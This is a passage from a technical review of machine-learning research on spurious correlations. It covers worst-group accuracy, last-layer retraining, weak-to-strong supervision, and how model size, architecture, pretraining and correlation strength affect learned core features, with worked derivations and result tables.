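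The networks with the planted bias were consistently more sensitive to the square. The effect was strongest when only the last layer was trained on the new task and weaker when every layer was. With full fine-tuning, the other architectures tested were less affected than the ResNet-18. Planting more squares made the original network more sensitive but didn't consistently increase the sensitivity that remained after transfer.

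Salman and colleagues then added squares to the new task's images at random, so that the square no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not remove it completely. This result is relevant to last-layer retraining, which also leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If pretraining has mixed the square with information the task needs in the same activations, a new last layer may be unable to separate them.

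Natural features gave similar results. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues first trained a network to distinguish old from young faces, using faces of 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then adapted it on faces of women only, half old and half young. The network still tended to label men as old and women as young. The bias remained when they added men, also balanced by age, to the second set.

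Unintended biases can also transfer. ImageNet networks associate a round yellow shape with the class "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has no tennis ball class, but when Salman and colleagues added yellow circles to its images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 shifted their predictions toward particular classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not affected.

These experiments measure predictions, so they don't establish that the core feature became harder to read. They do show that worst-group accuracy is an incomplete measure of pretrained features, because its groups cover only the spurious feature that researchers have labelled. A network could score 97% on every Waterbirds group and still respond to a yellow circle, because no test image contains one.

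### When a pretrained network learns from a weaker one

How useful a strong pretrained representation is also depends on the quality of the labels used to adapt it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies the case where another model provides those labels. A weak teacher model trains on a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one, and a stronger pretrained student model trains on the teacher's labels. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher.

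In Liu and colleagues' theory, the teacher and student models both already represent the core feature fully, but they differ in how much they mix it with features that identify the group. In a small version, the core feature is one number z, the teacher represents an example as (z, za, zb), and the student represents it as (z, zc), where a, b and c describe the group. The correct answer depends only on z, so the ideal weight on every other coordinate is 0.

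With noisy labels and limited data, the fitted weights won't be exactly 0. Suppose the weight on za is wrong by e, which makes the prediction wrong by e·z·a. If a has a mean of 0 in the majority group and 2 in the minority group, with a variance of 1 in both, its mean square is 1 in the majority and 5 in the minority. If z and a are independent, the same error in the weight causes five times as much squared error in the minority group. A student with fewer mixed coordinates has fewer weights to get wrong, so it needs less data to reach the same accuracy.

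The theory predicts that, with enough teacher-labelled examples, the student will outperform the teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of both datasets. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited examples. The gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the two shares grows. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data and standard image benchmarks, including Waterbirds, support these predictions.

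Because the difference is squared, making the student's data more balanced than the teacher's can reduce the gain. This differs from Hill and colleagues' finding that last-layer retraining helps when the new data have better group balance, because last-layer retraining uses correct labels. With correct labels, more minority examples provide more information about the core feature. Here the teacher supplies the labels, so extra minority examples can lead the student to copy more of the teacher's mistakes.

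Liu and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no group labels. After the student has trained on the teacher's answers, it trains again on only the examples it predicts most confidently, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They report consistent improvements across ten teacher–student pairs, particularly when the minority shares differ greatly.

The theory can't show whether stronger pretraining separates core features from group features more cleanly, because it assumes this. It does explain why two pretrained networks can differ in practice even when both contain the core feature in full. The network that mixes the core feature with fewer other features will need fewer examples to use it well, and a retrained score based on a few hundred images will partly reflect that difference.

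## Architecture and model size

ConvNext Large had better features for Waterbirds before fine-tuning than a ResNet-50 had after it. The two networks differ in design, size and pretraining data, any of which could explain the result. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues compared many more networks. They fine-tuned 78 on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and chest X-rays, and then retrained the last layers.

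The collection included AlexNet (an early convolutional network), ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, four sizes of ConvNext, and vision transformers from Small to Huge. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighboring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from each patch with information from every other patch.

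### Average accuracy as a guide to feature quality

Izmailov and colleagues plotted each network's average accuracy against its worst-group accuracy, before and after retraining. The average reflects the training set's mix of groups, so it measures performance on data like the training data.

Before retraining, the relationship between average and worst-group accuracy was roughly linear on the satellite images and X-rays but much looser on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, many networks had worst-group accuracy near 20%, with little relation to their average accuracy. The two measures were also only weakly related among the best networks on CelebA, whose worst-group accuracy lay between 40% and 50%. The highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 51%, came from a ResNet-101 that averaged 95.45%, while ConvNext XLarge averaged 96.2%.

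After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, and the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy. The X-rays were the exception, but on that dataset retraining often changes little and is a less direct measure of core-feature quality.

The top scores all came from ConvNext models pretrained on ImageNet-22k. ConvNext Large, which also had supervised training on ImageNet-1k, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. ConvNext Small reached 50.6% on the satellite images. Izmailov and colleagues tried only the smaller versions on that dataset to save computing time. The best entry on its public leaderboard had 47.6%, but the comparison isn't fair because standard entries don't fit a last layer to the newer validation images.

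Minority groups contribute very little to average accuracy, so networks with similar averages can have very different worst-group scores before retraining. That small contribution also can't explain why average accuracy predicts the worst-group score more closely after retraining. A likely reason is that a network with clearer bird features also makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images, for example when the background is ambiguous.

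Average accuracy requires no group labels, so the link can help in choosing a pretrained network. But it comes from comparing very different networks and may not hold for small changes to one network. When Izmailov and colleagues raised BERT's weight decay from 0 to 1 on MultiNLI, its average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.4%, while its retrained worst-group accuracy rose slightly. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identified noisy data as one reason accuracy on familiar data can stop tracking accuracy on shifted data.

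### Transformers and convolutional networks

Earlier in 2022, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li) reported an advantage for transformers. It compared vision transformers with BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on ResNets. Each network was pretrained on either ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, or ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million by the paper's count. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after ERM fine-tuning, with the original last layer.

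| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Tiny | 5.6 million | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| Transformer, Small | 21.8 million | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| Transformer, Base | 86.1 million | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| BiT, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| BiT, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| BiT, 50 layers, three times as wide | 211 million | 80.5% | 60.3% |

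The small transformer and the 50-layer BiT have almost the same number of parameters. With the larger pretraining dataset the transformer leads by 10.4 points, and with the smaller one it trails by 16.8. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that transformers are more likely to memorize training examples when they have had little pretraining. (The transformers in the last column also had different data augmentation during pretraining, so the columns differ in more than the amount of data.)

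Even with ample pretraining, transformers don't outperform every convolutional network. ConvNext Large, which is convolutional, reached 88.9% on Waterbirds before retraining in tests by Izmailov and colleagues. The base transformer's 89.3% has a standard deviation of almost 2 points over three runs, so the two scores are indistinguishable. Across all the networks they tested, Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. They used the same default settings for every network and acknowledge that these suited some transformers badly, so better tuning might favor transformers.

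Retraining the last layer raised ConvNext Large from 88.9% to 97.2%, so most of its errors had come from that layer. Ghosal and colleagues didn't retrain the last layers of their models, so their 10-point and 17-point gaps could reflect differences in the features, the last layers or both.

Their other test measures reliance on the background more directly. They pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both a water scene and a land scene, and counted how often a correct prediction on one image stayed the same on the other. The base transformer scored 93.9% and the widest BiT 92.9%, both with ImageNet-21k pretraining. This 1-point gap is much smaller than the 8.8-point gap in worst-group accuracy. The paired test averages over all birds, so a weakness confined to one group has little effect on the score.

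Ghosal and colleagues credit the transformers' success to global attention. At test time, they limited each patch's attention to nearby patches, and worst-group accuracy fell steadily as they tightened the limit. At the tightest limit, the network misclassified every image in the smallest group. But the network had trained with unrestricted attention, so the restriction itself could have caused errors, whether or not global attention protects against spurious features. ConvNext also did as well as the transformers without global attention. A fairer test would train transformers with local attention from the start.

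### Do larger networks do worse on minority groups?

Two years before these comparisons, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had found that larger models could do much worse on minority groups. An overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. They trained models of increasing size on a reweighted loss,

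average over training examples of [ loss / p_g ],

where p_g is the share of the training set in the example's group. Dividing by p_g gives every group the same total weight.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
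| Waterbirds, enough random features to fit everything | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. In the large models, the smallest groups had the highest test error even though the models had fitted them perfectly in training.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by proposing that, of the many ways a large model can reach zero training error, training favors those that require memorizing fewer examples. They tested this on 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of them in majority groups. Each example had 100 core coordinates with variance 100 and 100 spurious coordinates with variance 1, all with mean +1 or −1.

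The average of the core coordinates has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1. Its sign is wrong about 16% of the time, so a classifier that uses only the core feature must memorize about 480 examples. The average of the spurious coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is almost never wrong, and a classifier that uses only the spurious feature must memorize roughly the 300 minority examples. If the groups were equal in size, the spurious-only classifier would have to memorize about 1,500 examples, more than the core-only classifier.

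The simulation results are consistent with this count. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of large models leveled off at about 55%. Larger models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size, or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious signal with noise centered on zero.

### What random features can and can't show

In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained only a logistic regression on fixed features, so the result can't show that larger networks learn worse features. They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 to get a vector x, then computed m new features as ReLU(Wx), where W is a fixed random matrix and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They made the model larger by raising m from 1 up to 10,000.

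Adding random features doesn't remove information about the bird, since a classifier can give the new features a weight of zero. The best possible last layer therefore can't get worse as the number of random features, m, grows. Worst-group error still rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4%, so training must have found a worse last layer.

The CelebA experiment is more informative because Sagawa and colleagues trained every layer of a small ResNet, varying its width from 1 to 96. The wider networks could have learned less about men's hair color, or learned it but given it too little weight. Worst-group error with the original last layer would rise in both cases, so researchers would have to retrain the last layer at each width to distinguish them.

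Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with group reweighting, which gives each group equal weight. After full training, retraining the last layer cut worst-group error from 50.9% to 14.6%, so most of the error came from the last layer. The remaining error was about 4 points higher than that of an ERM network with a retrained last layer, and this gap may reflect poorer features. They tested only one network size, with pretrained weights, so the results don't show how the features change with width.

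### Larger networks under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance under ERM. They varied the depth and width of several convolutional families and BERT, starting from both pretrained and random weights, and trained every network until it fitted nearly all its training data. Larger pretrained networks did steadily better on the worst groups in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no significant difference on CelebA. Networks trained from random weights neither improved nor got worse with size.

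The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the papers used different training objectives. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ERM gave poor worst-group error at every model size. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ERM, worst-group error fell as they added features and settled at around 50%. With reweighting, it rose to at least 42.4%. Large models therefore do badly under both objectives, but reweighting makes small models much better, so increasing model size looks harmful when the comparison starts from a small reweighted model.

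This fits the earlier finding that group weights lose much of their effect once a network has fitted its training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) explains that, in theory, weighting the loss is optimal when a model has few parameters relative to the data, but fails to equalize accuracy across classes when the model has enough parameters to separate the training examples completely. The paper studies last-layer retraining as a case between these two.

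That intermediate case also affects measurements of large networks. The balanced Waterbirds set has 532 images, while a ResNet-18's final representation has 512 activations and a ResNet-50's has 2,048. The ResNet-50's new last layer therefore has four times as many weights to fit from the same images. If the fit is worse as a result, the retrained score will understate the quality of the larger network's features.

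### Bias in the last layer

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) asked in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* whether the bias of large networks lies in the representation or the classification layer. They trained networks with ERM, froze the representation and refitted the classifier, for instance on data with fewer examples from the dominant groups.

They also tried a correction that leaves every weight unchanged. The network's scores were consistently shifted for some groups, so they gave each value of the spurious feature its own decision threshold. If a network's scores for "blond" are 3 points lower for men than for women with the same hair, lowering the threshold by 3 for men would correct this. This works only if blond men still score higher than other men, so its success would mean the core information had reached the network's output. The method also requires knowing the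 spurious feature of every new image, which last-layer retraining doesn't.

With these corrections, larger networks could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Menon and colleagues conclude that, in certain settings, the bias can be restricted to the classification layer. Poor worst-group accuracy in a large network is therefore not good evidence of poor features. But they trained their networks with ERM, so their results don't establish whether the same was true of Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted CelebA networks.

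### Class balance changes the effect of size

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of model size also depends on how training balances the classes, such as blond and non-blond. Balancing classes, unlike balancing groups, requires no labels for the spurious feature. The researchers fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and five sizes of BERT, all pretrained on the same text, with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters.

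The experiments used several methods to balance the classes. Subsetting removes examples from the larger class. Upsampling draws examples of the smaller class more often, and upweighting increases their weight in the loss. A mixture method removes part of the larger class and then samples the two classes equally.

Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with the best balancing method for each dataset. The gains reached 12 points among networks that had fitted all their training data and 40 points among those that had not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size made no difference or lowered accuracy. The clearest declines occurred with upsampling and upweighting on CivilComments. Even with suitable balancing, accuracy on that dataset fell slightly once the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, whereas on Waterbirds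 and CelebA it kept rising.

Which method works depends on whether the minority groups are in the larger or smaller class. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, so subsetting cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. On CelebA, subsetting keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. Upsampling repeats the blond men more often, and LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfit to them.

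LaBonte and colleagues also repeated some of Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments. With class balancing, increasing ResNet size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change how accuracy varied with size. According to LaBonte and colleagues, Pham's team had trained only a linear classifier on frozen features for Waterbirds. If so, the improvement Pham's team saw with size on that dataset reflects what larger networks had learned in pretraining rather than how size affects learning from biased data.

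LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 networks as trained with ERM and no class balancing, but the 2020 paper states that its main results use the reweighted loss. This difference accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Pham and colleagues.

LaBonte and colleagues measured accuracy with the original last layers, so these results don't show whether size or class balance improved the features. They also examined the representation of one small network per dataset, but didn't compare representations across sizes. Within each class, they measured how far each group's activations spread along their most variable direction. The minority group almost always had the larger spread, even with class balancing. A wider spread could make a group harder to classify, but it doesn't measure how well a linear classifier can predict the core feature from the activations.

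### Separating size, design and pretraining

The linear trend in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which property of a network improves its features. The older designs, such as AlexNet and the standard ResNets, were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k all had newer designs, and many were also large. Better pretraining alone could explain much of the trend.

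Ghosal and colleagues' networks can be compared in pairs that differ in roughly one property. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy by 44.7 points for the base transformer and 20.2 points for the widest BiT. Model size mattered less, and its effect depended on pretraining. Going from the small to the base transformer raised accuracy by 3.8 points with ImageNet-21k but lowered it by 2.1 with ImageNet-1k. Tripling the width of the 50-layer BiT raised accuracy by 5.4 points with ImageNet-21k and lowered it by 3.2 with ImageNet-1k.

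These scores were measured before retraining, and Waterbirds exaggerates the benefit of pretraining on a dataset that labels many bird species. Izmailov and colleagues' language models on MultiNLI allow a comparison using scores measured after retraining.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, base | Worst-group accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
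| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

The larger version of each model scores 2.5 to 2.8 points higher after retraining. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa at either size adds more than 8 points, but the two differ in both design and pretraining, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each. The paper gives no error bars for these models, though the gain from size appears in both families. Before retraining, DeBERTa-Large leads DeBERTa-Base by only 0.8 points, so the original scores understate how much size improved its features.

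For images, the networks needed for a similar comparison already exist. Izmailov and colleagues' collection includes five ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and four sizes of ConvNext for each of two pretraining datasets. They fit one line to all the networks on each dataset. Fitting each family separately would show how much size improves core features when design and pretraining stay the same. Retraining the last layers of LaBonte and colleagues' six ConvNeXt-V2 networks would test the same thing and also show whether class balance changes the features as the network grows.

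## How correlation strength and minority-group size degrade core features

On Waterbirds, networks recognized birds about equally well whether they trained at 50% or 100% correlation, but all of them started from ImageNet weights. A network that starts from random weights has to learn the core feature from the biased data, and a strong correlation can slow or prevent that learning. A logistic regression with two inputs is enough to show why.

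### The gradient left for the core feature

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core input always equals y. The spurious input equals y in a share λ of the examples and −y in the rest. The model multiplies the core input by a weight w_c and the spurious input by a weight w_s, and adds the results. ERM then minimizes the average logistic loss,

λ ln(1 + e^(−(w_c + w_s))) + (1 − λ) ln(1 + e^(−(w_c − w_s))),

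where the first term covers the majority examples and the second the minority ones. Suppose training fits the spurious weight first, while w_c is still 0.

1. The model gives the correct label a probability of σ(w_s) = 1/(1 + e^(−w_s)) on majority examples and 1 − σ(w_s) on minority examples.
2. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_s is σ(w_s) − λ. It reaches zero when σ(w_s) = λ, which means w_s = ln(λ/(1 − λ)).
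3. The core input always matches the label, so every example contributes a gradient that raises w_c. Its size is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, or 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority example.
4. The average over all examples is λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

| Correlation λ | Fitted spurious weight | Gradient left for the core weight | Compared with no correlation |
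|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 1 | No finite value | 0 in the limit | 0% |

This is only an illustration, since a deep network also has to build its features, but it shows how uneven the effect of λ is. Going from no correlation to 80% reduces the gradient on the core weight by about a third. At 99%, the core weight starts growing about 25 times more slowly than it would without the correlation. At 100%, the spurious weight can keep growing forever, and as it grows, the gradient on the core weight shrinks toward zero.

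Minority examples contribute half of the remaining gradient, whatever the value of λ, and majority examples, which also contain the core feature, contribute the other half. At 99% correlation, each minority example contributes 99 times as much as a majority example, but there are 99 times as many majority examples.

The slowdown also eases with time. At λ = 0.95, the best spurious weight falls from 2.9 to about 1.6 by the time the core weight reaches 3. The core gradient is then 41% of what it would be at the same core weight without the spurious correlation, up from 19%. For any λ below 1, the core weight eventually overtakes the spurious one, and the model classifies the minority examples correctly.

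All of this assumes that training fits the spurious weight first, which wouldn't happen in a model with two equally strong inputs. When both weights are 0, the gradient is 1/2 on the core weight and only (2λ − 1)/2 on the spurious one. The spurious feature needs some advantage, such as a larger scale. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of the same form for very wide networks. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the start if

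β_s (2λ − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. (They write α for the share of majority examples, which is λ here.) At 95% correlation, the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% it has to be twice as strong, and at 60% five times. Correlation strength therefore affects which feature comes first as well as how much gradient is left for the other.

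The proof covers only an early part of training, when the expected prediction is right on majority examples and wrong on minority ones. Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images of landbirds on land. Its scores for the background alone settled much faster than its scores for the bird alone.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how learning one feature faster than the others limits what else a network learns. The network soon classifies the examples containing that feature correctly, and those examples then contribute little gradient for learning their other features.

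A two-layer network with 500 hidden units was trained to classify points in a plane in two versions of the same task. In the first, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. In the second, the points were shifted slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes. The network could then reach a negligible loss from horizontal position alone, and it did not use vertical position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, a different optimizer and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

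The small shift has much the same effect as removing the last minority examples from a dataset. As long as the easy feature predicts the wrong label for a few examples, the network can't reach zero loss without using the core feature.

They formally define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the same examples contain both, so that learning one affects the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

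Under that last assumption, the network's representations hardly change during training. The theorem therefore describes how strongly the output responds to a feature, but it can't establish that the feature became harder to decode from those representations.

### Dominoes from random weights

Kirichenko and colleagues tested readability in 2022 with Dominoes. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 epochs at correlations of 95%, 99% and 100%, for each kind of lower image (digits, garments and photographs). They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary images, on images with the upper digit blacked out, and after retraining the last layer ("decoded accuracy"). For comparison, they measured "optimal accuracy" by training and testing a network on images without the upper digit.

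At 95% and 99% correlation, decoded accuracy almost matched optimal accuracy on all three datasets. The networks also did better with the digit blacked out than on ordinary images, so the digit caused some of their errors. At 100%, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 0% on all three datasets because the networks relied on the digit alone. Decoded accuracy still remained high on the digit and garment datasets and fell substantially only on the photograph dataset.

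A control experiment in the appendix makes the result at 100% correlation less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the upper digit alone and then fitted a new last layer on the full images. The initial training images contained no garments or cars, so any success came from general-purpose visual features or from the new last layer.

| Lower image (core feature) | Decoded accuracy at 95% and 99% | Decoded accuracy at 100% | Control that trained only on the upper digit |
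|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | Close to optimal | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | Close to optimal | Similar to the control | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | Close to optimal | Similar to the control | 61.4% |

At 100% correlation, only the 7s and 9s show clear signs of learning from the core images. The network still distinguished the garments, but only as well as a network trained without them. For the photographs, the comparison suggests that the network learned almost nothing about cars and trucks from training at 100%. On a similar task, Shi and colleagues' supervised network scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

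The network may have learned the 7s and 9s because they are nearly as easy as the 0s and 1s. In the logistic model, both weights receive a gradient until the loss becomes small, even at 100% correlation. In that time, the network makes some progress on a core feature it can learn quickly, but cars and trucks take longer to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Very few images caused the jump between 99% and 100% correlation for the photographs. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training photographs of cars and trucks. If Kirichenko and colleagues used them all and held out 20%, a correlation of 99% left about 80 minority images. A network trained from scratch can hardly learn to tell cars from trucks with 80 photographs. Most of the information probably came from the majority images, and the minority images mattered because they kept the digit from predicting every label.

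### A finer scale of correlation

Three correlation levels are too few to show where the decline begins, but Kirichenko and colleagues tested more in an experiment with colored digits. They grouped the ten digits into five classes and gave each class its own color, except in a chosen fraction of images. They trained a small convolutional network for five epochs. The image counts below assume that the network trained on 90% of the 60,000 MNIST images.

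| Correlation | Minority images | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 10,800 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 2,700 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 270 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Between 80% and 95% correlation, the original score falls by 44 points and the retrained score by only 2, so nearly all the damage at these levels is in the last layer. From 95% to 99.5%, the retrained score falls another 11 points, more than the variation across three runs can explain. The representation gets worse only at correlations where the original network already fails on at least one group.

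The final 77.3% is well above the 20% that guessing would give, but this experiment has no control like the one for Dominoes. A network that learned only colors might also support a fairly accurate digit classifier, so the figure doesn't show that the network learned anything about digits at 100% correlation.

### How long the core feature takes to learn

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured the delay directly. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, another determines the spurious feature, and the rest are irrelevant. This lets them set the difficulty of each feature separately from λ.

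Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of feature, parity and staircase. A parity feature is the product of its positions, so it is +1 when the number of −1s is even. Knowing only some of the positions doesn't help predict the product, and the learning time grows exponentially with the number of positions. A staircase feature is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. A network can learn it one term at a time, which the researchers consider closer to how networks learn real images.

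They trained a two-layer network of width 100 on new examples at every step and counted how many epochs of 10,000 examples it took for the core correlation to reach 0.95. Core correlation is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones on data with equal-sized groups, so 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy.

Learning time barely changed with λ until about 0.8, then climbed steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the spurious feature has a larger gradient than the core feature only when λ is high enough, and because the spurious feature is harder to unlearn at high λ.

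The logistic model suggests that the threshold may not be sharp. Qiu and colleagues derive the same factor for a two-layer network. If one part of the network has already fitted the spurious feature and the rest is still near zero, the core gradient is 4λ(1 − λ) times its value without a correlation. The initial slowdown is the inverse of this factor, or 1.04 at λ = 0.6, 1.6 at 0.8, 2.8 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99. A smooth curve like this also looks flat at first and steep later.

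Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more. For parity features, the starting gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each position added to the product, where n is the length of the string. The network therefore fits a simple spurious feature early, which reduces the core feature's gradient from then on. A more complex spurious feature takes longer to fit, so the core feature keeps its full gradient for longer. But even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay.

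With unlimited new examples, the delay was all that happened. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

The results were worse with fixed training sets of 20,000 to 60,000 examples. On parity features, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Higher λ reduced final performance on both kinds of feature.

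Some of this damage was in the representation. The table compares a network trained without the spurious correlation to one trained with it and then given a last layer refitted on balanced data. The scores are core correlations, with the equivalent accuracy in brackets.

| Task | λ during biased training | Trained without a correlation | Trained with it, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, 10 spurious and 14 core positions, 60,000 examples | 0.9 | 0.76 (88%) | 0.62 (81%) |
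| Dominoes with cats and dogs as core, trucks and cars as spurious | 0.95 | 0.70 (85%) | 0.55 (77.5%) |

After retraining, both networks were still about 7 points short of optimal accuracy. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes, by contrast, decoded accuracy was close to optimal at 95% correlation. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than cars and trucks. The spurious feature here is also a photograph, which shows that a shortcut doesn't have to be simple to degrade the core feature.

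Qiu and colleagues also found that, on the Boolean tasks, some neurons specialized in the spurious positions and others in the core ones. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had substantial weights in a last layer trained to predict the bird, and 72 did in one trained to predict the background. Only 6 neurons were in both groups. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by lowering the weights on the spurious neurons. For parity features, it raised the ratio of core to spurious weights from 1.58 to 57.

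The spurious neurons stay specialized. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a neuron receives no gradient on the core positions late in training. These neurons use up part of the network's capacity, so a small network may never learn the core feature. The spurious feature remained readable at high λ, but at a λ of about 0.6 it became less readable as the network learned the core feature.

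Pretraining changed the picture. Pretrained networks on Dominoes were insensitive to the difficulty of the spurious feature and held up well at higher λ.

### The minority's share and its size

A correlation of 99% leaves 50 minority examples in a dataset of 5,000 and 50,000 in a dataset of 5 million. The average gradient in the logistic model is the same for both because it depends only on λ, but 50 examples are much easier to memorize than 50,000.

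Correlation strength and minority-group size are hard to separate because both depend on the total size of the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the total roughly constant, so a higher correlation reduced both the minority's share and its size. Changing one while holding the other fixed requires changing the number of majority examples, and with it the total.

#### Why the number of examples could matter

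Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that memorization can change how well a model learns core features even when the minority group's share of the data is fixed. They trained a linear model on data with a 90% spurious correlation, where the spurious feature had a larger scale than the core feature. When these two features were the only useful inputs, the model learned the spurious feature first. But it could fit the minority examples only by using the core feature, so it eventually did well on new minority examples too.

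In the other version, each example also had its own random noise. As in Holstege and colleagues' toy model, the classifier used this noise to memorize the minority examples. It could then fit the training data without relying on the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

The split was 90% to 10% in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Bayat and colleagues varied whether memorization was possible, not the number of minority examples, so the link to minority-group size is an inference. With a fixed amount of noise to exploit, 50,000 exceptions should be harder for a model to memorize than 50.

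The ability to memorize the exceptions also doesn't always prevent a network from learning the core feature. A ResNet-20 that trains for 500 epochs could probably memorize about 80 photographs, yet in Dominoes at 99% correlation the cars and trucks were almost fully readable. The outcome may depend on whether the network learns the core feature before it has memorized the exceptions.

In very small groups, irrelevant features can also match the class by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a rare class with n examples and an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all examples at random. If n = 1, the feature always matches the class. The chance that it has the same value in all n examples is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 16 for five examples and 1 in 512 for ten. Among a thousand such features, about 62 would match by chance with five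 examples and about two with ten.

The risk that a network fits a rare class through accidental features depends on the number of rare examples rather than their share, although examples from the common class can show that a feature is useless. A network could fit a minority group in the same way. The risk from single features disappears quickly as the number of rare examples grows. With 50 examples, the network would have to combine many features, which is closer to memorization.

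#### Why the share could matter on its own

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a small minority share can prevent a network from learning the core feature when memorization is impossible. Their input has d positions, each +1 or −1. The core feature is whether the first two positions differ. This determines the label, but neither position is informative alone. The third position, the spurious feature, predicts the label directly. They train both layers of a two-layer network on new examples at every step.

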